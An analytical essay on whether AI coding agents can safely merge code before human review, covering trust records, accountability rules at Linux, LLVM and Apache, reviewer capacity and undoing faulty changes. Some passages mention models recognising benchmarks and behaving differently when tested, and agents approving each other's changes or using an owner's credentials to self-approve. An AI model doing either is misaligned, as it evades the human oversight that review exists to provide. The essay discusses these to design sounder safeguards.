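People betray trust as well. Around the end of 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the xz library, which most Linux systems include. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed the library's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with hidden code that let whoever held a secret key run commands on certain servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and published the discovery on 29 March. Most systems in everyday use hadn't yet received the new version.

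Jia Tan's record was real, and the early patches did what they were supposed to. That record was good evidence of skill and knowledge of the project, but no evidence of good intentions. The case also weakens two of the contrasts between agents and people. Messages from strangers influenced a human maintainer too, and one person's code nearly reached an enormous number of machines, so an agent doesn't have to be incorruptible to compare well with people.

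Agents also have an advantage over any human candidate for committer, because a project can test them as much as it likes. Cuadron and Gupta gave each model eight attempts at every chain, or about 44,800 requests. That is more than the number of commits in Apache's archive, which a whole community took years to produce. A tester can also repeat an old situation exactly with an agent, whereas a human reviewer can't forget a known bug and look for it afresh. After Anthropic found the bug in Claude Code's memory, it had two of its models review the faulty pull requests again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't.

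Testing is a good way to check an agent's skill and whether a new version has lost an old habit. It is less reliable if the agent behaves differently in real work than in tests. Badertdinov and Golubev caution that models may recognise a benchmark and that their behavior there may not carry over to real work. Test results therefore can't entirely replace a record of real changes.

### What a record can justify

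This evidence supports a much narrower trust than a committer receives. It applies to one configuration, including the model version, harness, effort setting and standing instructions. If any of these changes, the old record is still a reason to expect good work, but it no longer justifies skipping approval before a commit.

Trust in an agent should also be limited to a type of task, because a record of fixes is little evidence of how well it builds features. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that in one period projects merged from about 35% to 97% of agents' pull requests, depending on the task. An agent's overall record may also mostly reflect how people use it. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of the commits it made directly, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits.

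Trust in an agent should also be limited to part of the codebase. FreeBSD's experience with WireGuard showed that human committers need the same limit. LLVM's exception for components that a developer owns is a sensible model for agents too.

Meta's 60-day record for each RACER runbook comes closest to this in practice, but a rolling window isn't quite enough. If Meta changed the model halfway through, half of the record would describe the old model, so the count should restart with the new one.

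Narrow records take longer to become informative because each contains fewer changes. Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. Before switching models, a team can have the new version redo a sample of past tasks, especially those that went wrong, and compare the results. It can then require approval for the new version's first real changes of each type. Within a type, it can keep requiring approval for changes that gave the agent trouble, such as those that took many commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, in the same project, a merged pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

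The team also has to be ready to withdraw trust because of faults found elsewhere. If another project finds a serious fault in work by the same version of the agent, the team has little reason to wait for the fault to appear in its own code, even if the agent's record there is clean.

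## Who answers for an agent's change

Withdrawing trust from an agent stops it from merging more changes without approval, but somebody still has to explain and repair the changes it has already merged. Under commit-then-review, the committer did this, and everyone knew whom to ask because the committer's name was on the change.

This accountability reduced harm in three ways. Committers took care before merging because they expected questions. They were available afterwards to explain and repair the change. And they could lose the right to merge if they kept breaking things or ignored complaints.

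### How much of this an agent can do

A team can get some of the care by giving the agent instructions. The current Linux kernel documentation's rules for AI assistants require an agent that thinks it has found a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, build and test the fix, and discard any fix that doesn't work. The agent must also state anything it couldn't build or test. A tired volunteer might skip some of these steps, and a well-configured agent may be more thorough. But instructions cover only the checks somebody thought of in advance. A committer who expects to be questioned also considers what colleagues might ask, and may hold back a change that still seems wrong. An agent can report doubts too, but unlike the committer, it loses nothing if it reports too few.

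Agents are more available than people but worse at explaining their changes. Matt Macy had moved on by the time others found the faults in FreeBSD's WireGuard code, whereas a team can start an agent at any hour, and agents already write most of the follow-up fixes to their own merged changes. But a new session usually starts without any memory of the session that wrote the change. It can infer a plausible reason from the code, but that may not be the agent's original reason. The kernel's developers advise having an agent write a fix in the session that found the bug, because its "reasoning context remains present".

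People forget their reasons too, and a committer asked about a two-year-old change may also be guessing. But at Apache, most questions came within a day of the merge, when the committer still remembered. A team can preserve some of an agent's reasons by saving them with the change. In the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to include their prompts when a few prompts produced most of the code, and a summary when the session was longer. Prompts show what the person wanted but not which alternatives an agent rejected during six hours of unattended work, so the agent has to keep notes on those.

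The threat of losing commit rights has no equivalent for an agent. A project can block an agent that causes trouble, as Meta does with some of its runbooks, and this prevents more faults from the same source. But the threat also deters people before anything goes wrong, because they value their standing among colleagues. An agent has no standing to protect, and everyone else can keep using the same model after one project blocks it. The company selling the agent has a reputation, but one bad merge in one project does little harm to it.

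### What Linux, LLVM and Apache require

Projects usually make a person answer for an agent's work. Linux's maintainers agreed on this principle in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they treated human accountability as non-negotiable and did not want purely machine-generated submissions. LLVM adopted an AI tool policy in early 2026. The Apache Software Foundation published guidance on generated code in 2023, before agents could carry out whole tasks.

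| | Linux kernel | LLVM | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the change | The person submitting it, who must review all AI-generated code and sign off | The contributor, who must read all AI-generated code before asking others to review it | The contributor, who must make sure the project may legally use the code |
| What the contributor discloses | The tools used, in the covering message or change description | Substantial AI-generated content | The tool used, as a recommended practice |
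| Whether an agent may act alone | No, it may not sign off or send anything | No, a person must approve its actions | No specific rule |

A contributor to Linux adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a person can legally certify this, so agents must not add the line. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works, so Linux separately requires the submitter to review AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Apache's guidance is also mostly about licensing, and leaves code quality to each project's ordinary review.

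Linux and LLVM also expect the contributor to understand the change. Linux's contributors must be able "to defend everything you submit", and maintainers may reject work without detailed review if its author can't. LLVM expects contributors to answer reviewers' questions about their work. Neither project lets an agent hold a committer's position. But LLVM still allows review after the merge for small changes that nobody is likely to oppose, so a committer could presumably read such a change from an agent and merge it before anyone else reviews it.

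### Linux drops its disclosure tag

Christian Brauner proposed keeping Linux's "Assisted-by" tag for AI-assisted changes but dropping the model's name from it. The kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the whole tag, partly because it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying changes. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. Reviewers would have learned more about the person's own contribution from that list than from a model's name.

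About 30 maintainers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays a count in which 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. That figure isn't directly comparable with the count, which covers changes rather than contributors, but few people doubted that AI use was far more common than the tags suggested. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

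Contributors who disclosed their use of AI risked a harsher reception than those who hid it. One developer on the kernel's mailing list answered that hiding it carries a penalty too, since kernel development depends heavily on trust and maintainers will be stricter with people who deceive them. This penalty is an example of the third effect of accountability, applied to the person who used the agent. It only affects people who want to keep contributing, and only if someone discovers the deception.

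Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart wanted the project to keep some way of setting expectations about AI use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. Contributors still take full responsibility for what they submit, and the separate guidelines on generated content stay in place (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

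Dropping the tag therefore reduces accountability little, because the person who signs off answers for the code either way. It does remove a warning that this person may know the code less well than if they had written it. But so few people use the tag that reviewers already can't conclude much from its absence.

### Torvalds's own patch

Within days of the Prague meeting, Torvalds posted ten changes meant to reduce a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), quoting The New Stack, reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in time, and raised concerns about how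 the code freed memory. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the same bottleneck.

Hardly anyone is better placed to answer for kernel code than Torvalds, so this case shows that a knowledgeable person directing an agent can still miss a serious fault. Accountability worked well afterwards, since everyone knew who had posted the code and he found a successor who already understood the problem. Torvalds's reviewers also saw the code before anyone merged it, so they had time to find the fault and arrange the handover without the fault affecting anyone.

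### "You land it, you own it"

The Claude Code team's version of the remedy is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges an agent's change answers for it, as a committer did at Apache, and remains responsible for repairing it even if the agent's session has ended.

The rule does less to ensure care on this team because machines now do most of the code reading. Wang calls asking whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. An owner on this team may therefore have relied on tests and machine review for much of the change.

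Ownership becomes harder to follow when agents find their own work. O'Reilly reports a case from Anthropic in which a problem was waiting for an employee named Cat. A teammate's Claude noticed that nobody had dealt with it and fixed it. Cat learned of this only when her own Claude found that the other had already merged a change. Under the team's rule, the teammate would own the fix. But a colleague might well have asked Cat about it first, possibly before she knew the fix existed.

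An agent that runs on a schedule, as OpenAI's clean-up scans do, may make changes that nobody specifically asked for. The team has to name an owner for its changes when it sets up the schedule. Otherwise it will look for one only after something has broken, when the engineers who could take responsibility have the most reason to avoid it.

### When a bot's approval counts as a person's

Companies often require one person to make a change and another to authorise it, a principle called separation of duties. Coding agents can defeat it while still meeting a project's approval requirement. Anthropic warns that if a project requires one approval, GitHub can count an approving review from a bot. One agent could then write a change and another could approve it, with no person involved.

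Anthropic recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people assigned to particular files, and making sure that every file has an owner and every owner is a person. It also recommends some settings that close ways around the rule:

- New commits cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one version and merge another.
- Nobody can bypass the rule, including administrators in a hurry.
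- Agents have no access to code owners' login credentials. An agent logged in as an owner could approve its own change, and the record would show the owner's name.

These settings leave one gap. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the record may show the agent as author and the engineer as approver, which looks like separation of duties even though only one person took part. A project that wants two people's judgement has to prevent whoever gave the agent its task from approving the result.

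### Why merge logs can't show who decided

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, tried to find out who has the power to merge agents' changes. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev collection, which involve five AI coding tools and come almost entirely from mid-2025. For each pull request, they identified who made the first commit and, if the request was merged, which account merged it. They classified an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or if its name contained a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude".

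Accounts classified as agents performed only 54 of the merges (0.24%). Most of these accounts were general automation bots rather than coding agents. In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had reviewed the pull request before the bot merged it, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review.

A person may have played a part in even those 21 cases. A maintainer might have set GitHub to merge the change as soon as its tests passed, or waived the usual review for that change. An agent that decided alone could leave the same record. To tell these apart, a researcher would need the project's merge settings, but GitHub shows a project's protection rules only to people with administrative access. Chung and Hassan therefore treat the 21 cases, 0.07% of the pull requests they studied, as an upper limit on how many agents could have decided alone.

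That limit is stated too confidently, because a log can also show an agent's merge as a human's. Many agents run on a developer's computer and use the developer's account, and Chung and Hassan's method would count any merge by such an agent as human. The figure is also out of date, since companies such as Vercel now let low-risk changes merge without human review.

A merge by a person also doesn't show that the person read the change. Among pull requests that people had started with OpenAI's tool, 76.6% were merged without any recorded review, though some of those developers must have read the code. Where a review is recorded, a thorough reading looks the same in these logs as half a minute followed by "looks good to me". Chung and Hassan use endorsement to mean that someone clearly accepted a particular change. They distinguish it from accountability, which means that someone is responsible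 for the change once it is in the code, so a team can be accountable for a change that nobody endorsed.

### An owner who hasn't read the change

Naming an owner for a change doesn't by itself mean that anyone understands it. An owner who hasn't read the change can be blamed for it but can't explain it any better than a colleague could, and in practice will ask an agent. Reviewers already complain that more authors can't explain their changes.

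It often won't be worth an owner's time to read the changes for their own protection. Suppose an engineer owns 100 agent changes, of which five are faulty. Reading a change takes ten minutes, and reading them all reveals 60% of the faults. The engineer would spend nearly 17 hours to prevent three faults, or about 5.6 hours for each one. If the company loses 20 hours of work to each merged fault, it should want the engineer to read the changes. But if an agent can write the fix in a few minutes and nobody minds much, reading isn't worth the engineer's time, because a fault does them far less harm than losing 5.6 hours. If colleagues trace only half the faults back to their owners, reading is worthwhile for the engineer only if being caught is worse than losing about 11 hours.

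When agents repair their own mistakes, owners have less reason to prevent them. Apache's committers usually had to fix their mistakes themselves, besides being embarrassed by them. A company can restore some of this incentive by putting owners on call, since an engineer who may be woken at night by a bad change has good reason to check it first. It can also audit merged changes, which makes faults more likely to be found.

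Harsher penalties won't help an owner who has no time. An engineer with an hour a day for reading can review six changes at ten minutes each. If 30 changes arrive each day, the engineer can merge six and leave the rest waiting, or merge all 30, 24 of them unread. A company that praises engineers for the number of changes they merge should expect them to merge changes they haven't read.

### Managers and release engineers

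People already answer for work they haven't read. A manager answers for a department's mistakes, and a release engineer answers for a release containing thousands of other people's changes. Torvalds releases each version of Linux, and the latest cycle included 18,533 changes, more than anyone could read carefully in about two months.

This works mainly because somebody else has read the changes and can answer questions about them. Torvalds takes most changes from maintainers responsible for parts of the kernel, who took them from contributors, and the sign-offs record who handled each one. When a change causes trouble, he can follow those names to someone who knows the code. If an agent wrote the change and the contributor only skimmed it, the sign-offs still list everyone who handled it, but none of those people understood it.

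Managers also control how the work gets done. They choose whom to trust with a task and can stop work that is going badly. A release engineer sees test results and can delay the release. Because they have this control, people judge them by whether they ran a sensible process, and seldom blame them for an ordinary bug that got through it. It would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible for a department they couldn't direct.

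An engineer can answer for an agent in the same way if they have that kind of control. As the agent's owner, the engineer would decide which parts of the code it may change and which checks it must pass, and could stop it without asking permission. After a failure, colleagues would ask whether those decisions were reasonable, not why the owner had missed a particular fault in the code. The owner needs enough time to follow the agent's record, which limits how many agents one person can usefully own.

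This arrangement gives the team someone to improve the process, but still no one who remembers why the agent made a particular change. A manager can usually ask the employee who did the work, but an agent's owner can find out only if someone saved the instructions, the agent's notes and the test results with the change. A team that merges unread code therefore needs to save them every time.

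## Whether reviewers can keep up with the size and number of agent changes

Saved instructions and notes help a team investigate an unread change after it has failed. Apache's developers usually caught problems sooner, because colleagues read merged changes within hours. They could keep up because the changes were small and there were only about nine a day. Agents tend to make larger changes and many more of them.

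### A backlog of merged changes

Suppose agents submit 100 changes every working day and the team can read 60. After ten days, 400 changes are unread. If changes need approval before merging, those 400 wait in a queue, where they do no harm but aren't useful yet, so the people who asked for them will complain until somebody reads them. Under commit-then-review, all 400 are already in the program, and other changes build on some of them. The people who asked for them already have what they wanted, so nobody has a pressing reason to clear the backlog.

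If 5% of changes are faulty, 50 of the 1,000 changes submitted in those ten days are faulty. The team has read 30 of these 50 and, if it notices 60% of the faults it reads, has caught 18 and missed 12. The program contains those 12 faulty changes if the team must approve changes before merge, and 32 under commit-then-review, because the 20 that nobody has read are also merged.

If the team reads the oldest changes first, it gets to every change eventually, but the wait keeps growing. A change merged at the end of the tenth day has 400 changes ahead of it, which take nearly seven days to read. After 50 working days, the wait is about 33 days. The damage grows faster than the backlog because there are more unread faults each day and each stays in the code longer. If the same shortfall lasts twice as long, it causes about four times as much damage.

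If the team reads the newest changes first, it promptly reviews 60 of each day's changes after they are committed and never reviews the other 40. Reviewers in the old mailing-list archives rarely raised an issue more than a week after a merge, which suggests that people would do something like this.

A short surge is less serious. If the agents later slow to 40 changes a day, the team clears its backlog of 400 in 20 days. But if the shortfall lasts, the backlog keeps growing. A team that reads 60 changes a day and receives 63 will have about 750 unread after a working year.

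Larger changes have the same effect as more changes. A team that can read 60 changes a day at 71 lines each can read 4,260 lines a day. If the changes grow to 302 lines each, the team can read only 14 a day.

### How large agents' changes are

Those two sizes are the medians for people's changes and for one group of agents' changes in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026). The paper covers 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure code and were opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Infrastructure code describes the servers, networks and access permissions a system needs, so that a tool can set them up automatically. Some of the agents' pull requests were openly labelled. Others usually came from a developer's account, and only traces in the commits revealed that an agent had worked on them. The median of 302 lines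 is for these undisclosed agents.

Kraishan gives medians for each agent from an older sample of general software that ends in July 2025. The reading times in the table assume the pace of 50 lines every ten minutes that Entropic Thoughts cites.

| Who made the change | Median lines changed | Minutes to read |
|---|---|---|
| *General software, to July 2025 (Kraishan)* | | |
| People | 52 | 10 |
| Devin | 61 | 12 |
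| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 13 |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 15 |
| Cursor | 96 | 19 |
| Claude Code | 495 | 99 |
| *Infrastructure code, to May 2026 (Barrak and colleagues)* | | |
| People | 71 | 14 |
| Agents, disclosed | 247 | 49 |
| Agents, undisclosed | 302 | 60 |

Even the people's changes are larger than the 12 to 35 lines that were typical of commit-then-review in the older projects.

The sizes of agents' and people's changes overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen infrastructure change by an undisclosed agent would be larger than a randomly chosen one by a person about 65% of the time. Barrak and colleagues compared sizes across all projects rather than within each one, so part of the gap may come from agents working more often in projects where everyone's changes are large. The type of work probably explains little of the gap for undisclosed agents, because the study did not establish a difference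 between the kinds of changes they and people made. Disclosed agents, however, created new infrastructure more often than people did, and new infrastructure tends to take more lines.

Large changes are a particular concern in infrastructure code because one or two lines can open a network to outsiders. When agents added to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their changes gave some person or program wider access. The developer often wanted this, but to check it, a reviewer has to find those lines among a few hundred others. Projects accepted the changes despite their size, merging 87.4% of undisclosed agents' pull requests, compared with 78.9% of people's. Within the same project, however, the agents' pull requests were merged slightly less often than people's.

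In Kraishan's sample, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first review by a person, while the other agents' waited one to four hours. Kraishan thinks the size of Claude Code's pull requests is a plausible reason for the longer wait. Under commit-then-review, a fault in one of them would have been live for those extra hours. However, the sample has only 459 pull requests by Claude Code.

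Agents' changes need not be large, since Devin's and Codex's were barely larger than people's. How a team uses an agent seems to matter at least as much as which agent it uses. Codex's median was 63 lines in public projects, but pull requests in OpenAI's agent-written repository averaged more than 600. A few huge changes can raise an average, but probably not tenfold. A team that wants smaller changes can tell its agent to keep each one under, say, 100 lines and have an automated check reject anything larger.

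### How fast the number of merges is growing

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure appears to be a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 1,000 merges on a January weekday, 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

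If each change took ten minutes to read, reading all 30,401 would take about 5,000 engineer-hours. Many of the changes may be mechanical edits that need much less time. But even one minute per change would add up to about 500 hours, and one minute is hardly enough to understand what most changes are for. Anthropic lists source control, builds and automated testing as the things that now hold its developers back. Human review isn't on the list, which makes sense if people no longer read most changes. Anthropic expects the growth to continue and calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite".

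Adams and colleagues report that diffs per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and attribute more than 80% of that increase to agents. The diffs that people landed also grew, averaging 105.9% more lines. If both averages describe the same diffs, each developer was producing about three times as much code as the year before. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, which lands many low-risk diffs without waiting for a person.

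Most companies merge far fewer changes. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 70, still fewer than the 90 a day that FreeBSD's developers once divided among themselves. If each of the 70 changed 52 lines, the median for people in Kraishan's sample, reading them all would take about 12 hours a day, or an hour each for a dozen engineers. At 302 lines each, it would take about 70 hours. At a company of this scale, whether people can read everything may depend on the size of the changes.

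Public projects are seeing more agent changes too. In the infrastructure projects that Barrak and colleagues studied, agents opened fewer than 100 pull requests a month before May 2025. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, more than a fifth of that month's total.

### Review at 655 firms

The most extensive evidence on how reviewers cope comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The two Harvard economists obtained data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data include code changes, reviews, calendar events and entries in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks. The November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

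Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and a similar firm in October. Between February and June, review times rise by 60% at the first firm and 10% at the second, which doesn't have agents yet. The 10% presumably reflects things that affected both firms, so they would attribute most of the rest to the agents. This works only if the two firms would have changed in the same way without agents. They argue that much of the variation in timing comes from how long firms take to complete security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast the firms were going to grow. The estimates could still be wrong if firms tended to adopt agents just as they were starting ambitious projects.

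Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a developer's essay on the update, gives these estimates:

| Measure | Change after the firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks completed | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
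| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

The increase in completed tasks is only borderline significant. Lines of code rose slightly more than pull requests did, so the average pull request grew by about 6%. The reviewers' main problem was therefore the number of changes, unlike at Meta, where the size of changes grew more than their number.

Labour spent on review rose almost exactly as much as lines of code did, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before, though this is a rough comparison of two estimates. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. These firms appear to have kept reviewing code this closely by having engineers write less code and by accepting longer waits.

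Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the volume of code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew that claim after seeing these results, but cautioned that firms that pay to measure their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

A third reservation matters more for commit-then-review. The researchers could measure the time to approval because these changes went through approval. When a change can't be merged until somebody has read it, a shortage of reviewers delays work that people are waiting for, which gives managers a reason to move engineers to review. If the same firms had merged first, the shortage would have caused no delay, and managers might not have noticed it. The study shows that firms can find more time for review when unread changes hold up their work, but it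 is much weaker evidence that they would find the time when changes are merged before review.

The burden is probably still growing. In an August version of the paper, with data to March 2026 and a somewhat different set of firms, the increases were 30% for lines and 23% for pull requests. Both versions average over whole firms, including engineers who rarely use agents, so the reviewers of heavy users will have seen larger increases.

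*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that three generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Slow review could cause this gap, but so could slow testing or commits that contribute little to a release.

### When reading was faster than writing

Osmani argues that code review relied on people reading code faster than others could write it. If a change takes an hour to write and ten minutes to read, one reviewer can keep up with six authors. If an agent writes the same change in two minutes, keeping up with that agent takes five reviewers working without a break, and a developer can run several agents at once.

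Firms can assign more people to review, as those in Chen and Stratton's study did. This restores the original condition that people read every change, but only up to a point. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. If they did nothing else, they could review about seven to ten times as much as now. Anthropic's merges grew by more than that, about twelvefold, between May and the September peak.

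New reviewers also can't start at full speed. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the study. He concludes that a firm's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its system, a number that hiring raises only slowly. A firm-wide average can hide a shortage of reviewers for one part. A firm might be able to read 60 of its 100 daily changes overall, but 30 of the 100 might be in a billing system that only two people understand.

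### Splitting changes

Projects can restore the condition that changes are small by asking agents to split large ones. Developers often resist this request because splitting finished work is tedious, but an agent can do it quickly and as often as asked. A reviewer who gets four 75-line changes instead of one 300-line change can consider each separately and object to one without holding up the rest.

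The reviewer still has about 300 lines to read and now has four changes to keep track of, so splitting doesn't restore low volume. It can make commit-then-review harder when each part builds on the one before, because the agent may merge the fourth part before anyone has read the first. Splitting also works badly when the parts make sense only together. For example, one part may remove a security check because another part adds it somewhere else, and a reviewer who reads only the removal will either raise a false alarm or assume that the check exists elsewhere.

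### Having machines read

Machine review is the only one of these remedies that can keep pace with tens of thousands of changes a day. A model can review each change within minutes of its submission, so the faults it can detect needn't stay in the program for long. However, commit-then-review assumed that a colleague would read the change. A project that relies on machine review replaces that condition with the assumption that the model will catch enough of what a colleague would have caught.

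Adams and colleagues report that RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. Even in this routine work, then, people helped revise the other 41%, though some of those revisions may have been minor.

So far, AI review has mostly added to human review. By Woodruff's account, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing, and reviews took longer. Newman and colleagues found that all but 1% of their respondents had experience of AI review, while more than half said it had become harder to keep up. AI review saves little time if the reviewer still has to read the whole change as well as the AI's comments.

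An AI reviewer would save much more time if firms let it replace the human reader, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Chen and Stratton simulated software production over the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4%. The gap shows how much a firm might expect to gain from faster review, although five-year forecasts are unreliable for a technology that changes every few months. Woodruff worries about how firms will pursue that gain. They could help people read faster, with smaller changes and better tests, or they could let a model approve more changes. Both shorten the time to approval, so a manager who tracks only that time can't tell which the firm has done.

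### Merging only what people can read

Limiting agents' output to what people can read restores low volume and a human reader. In the backlog example, the agents would submit 60 changes a day instead of 100. A project that merges first could instead limit the number of merged changes that nobody has read. At 60 unread changes, say, the agents would have to stop merging until somebody caught up. Unread changes would then delay other people's work, as they do under approval before merge, which would give somebody a reason to clear the backlog. The limit would have to apply separately to each part of the code, because people who know the website can't help the two who know the billing system.

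Meta also caps the daily output of RACER's runbooks, but it does so to keep any one runbook from flooding the queue of diffs waiting to land. The caps apply to diffs that land without a person's review, and a cap of 2,000 a day is clearly too high to be based on how much people can read.

With a limit, the team loses the benefit of the changes it doesn't make. In the earlier example of ordinary faults and a rare leak, an unread change does an average of three hours' harm, two of them from the leak, so a change worth a day's work to the project is worth merging even if nobody reads it. A limit makes sense where changes are worth less than the harm they risk, as with many trivial changes and changes to code that handles payments or passwords.

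The loss may be smaller than it looks, because a team that can merge only 60 changes a day will drop the least valuable ones first. Reviewers already complain that agents write code for situations that may never arise. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code and having authors check their own generated code before anyone else reviews it.

Some companies reward engineers for merging more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Under such a target, engineers get no credit for deciding that a change isn't worth making, and they can raise their score by splitting one change into four. Between 2024 and 2026 the company's code grew from about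 4 million lines to 6.5 million.

A limit on unread changes also depends on people truthfully recording what they have read. When 60 unread changes are blocking everyone's work, the quickest way to let agents merge again is to mark some changes as read without reading them. A project can make this harder by asking readers to write a sentence about what each change does, and by occasionally having a second person read a change marked as read.

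## Whether an agent's mistakes can still be undone cheaply

Some faults will get past people even if they record honestly what they have read, so merging first is safe only if the team can easily undo the damage. Apache's developers usually had to revert only a few dozen lines. An agent's change may be much larger, and many later changes may depend on it. The agent may also have altered databases, cloud accounts or websites, which reverting the code won't restore.

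### Code, running systems and everything outside them

A team may have to undo changes to the code, to the behavior of a running system, or to things outside both. Suppose an online shop's agent merges three faulty changes, one of which breaks the layout of the returns page. Reverting that change restores the earlier code exactly, because version control keeps every previous state of the merged code.

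Another change splits each customer's address into separate fields for street and city. Within an hour, 500 customers have saved addresses in the new form. A revert restores the old code, which reads a single address field that is empty for those 500 customers. Someone has to convert their records before the shop works as it did. If the new version dropped part of each address, such as the flat number, no conversion can recover it.

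The last change emails customers receipts that show somebody else's address. Reverting it stops the emails but can't recall the ones already sent. Similarly, replacing a leaked password limits further damage but doesn't undo anything somebody has already done with the old one.

### Later changes built on a faulty one

Even the text of the code becomes harder to restore as more changes follow a faulty one. The team could return to the code as it was before the fault, but would lose everything merged since. A revert instead undoes only the faulty change, removing the lines it added and putting back the lines it removed. If a later change has edited the same lines, version control reports a conflict, and somebody has to work out what the combined code should be.

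Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates delivery charges but gets the tax wrong, and forty later changes use the function. Removing it breaks all forty. The team can remove those changes too, rewrite them, or correct the function. Correcting it is usually the least work, but it requires someone to understand the fault, and avoiding that is the main advantage of a revert.

A revert can also go through without a conflict and still do damage. Say a faulty change makes a function return cents instead of dollars, and later changes elsewhere divide its result by 100 to compensate. Reverting the faulty change then means customers are charged a hundredth of the correct amount. A revert therefore needs testing like any other change.

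At Apache, most first replies came within about 13 hours, by which time developers had merged about five more changes. At its September peak of more than 30,000 merges a day, Anthropic would have merged about 16,000 in that time. How hard a mistake is to undo depends on how many of those later changes use or edit the faulty code. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 99.5% after five changes but only 37% after 1,000. In a codebase so large that the chance is one in 100,000, a clean revert would still be 85% likely after 16,000 changes. High volume is therefore worst when agents keep returning to the same code, for example to build a feature in several steps. Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment also failed more often when they built on their own undetected mistakes, so the later changes may need fixing too.

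### Faster searches and repairs

Agents make much of this work easier. Developers can find which change caused a fault by bisection. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat. Searching 16,000 changes this way takes 14 tests, and doubling the number of changes adds one more. An agent can write a test that reproduces the fault, run the search, prepare the revert and rewrite the changes that depended on the faulty one, perhaps before an engineer has read the alert.

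Bisection depends on a test that reliably detects the fault. If a fault appears in only one run in 100, the agent has to run each version about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault if it is there. Quick repairs don't help until somebody notices the problem. In the harm formula, agents mainly reduce c, the effort of removing a fault. They reduce T only by the time people used to spend searching for the fault and repairing it.

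Companies publish the share of changes they revert but rarely how long a revert takes or how often one fails. A team could measure this itself by having an agent take 100 changes merged yesterday and 100 merged a month ago, revert each one separately in a private copy, and run the tests. If 95 of yesterday's changes revert cleanly but only 60 of last month's do, a review that arrives after a month will often be too late for a simple revert. Feature switches like the Claude Code team's avoid this problem for a while because they turn a feature off without removing its code, but other features may come to rely on that feature being on.

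### Three deleted databases

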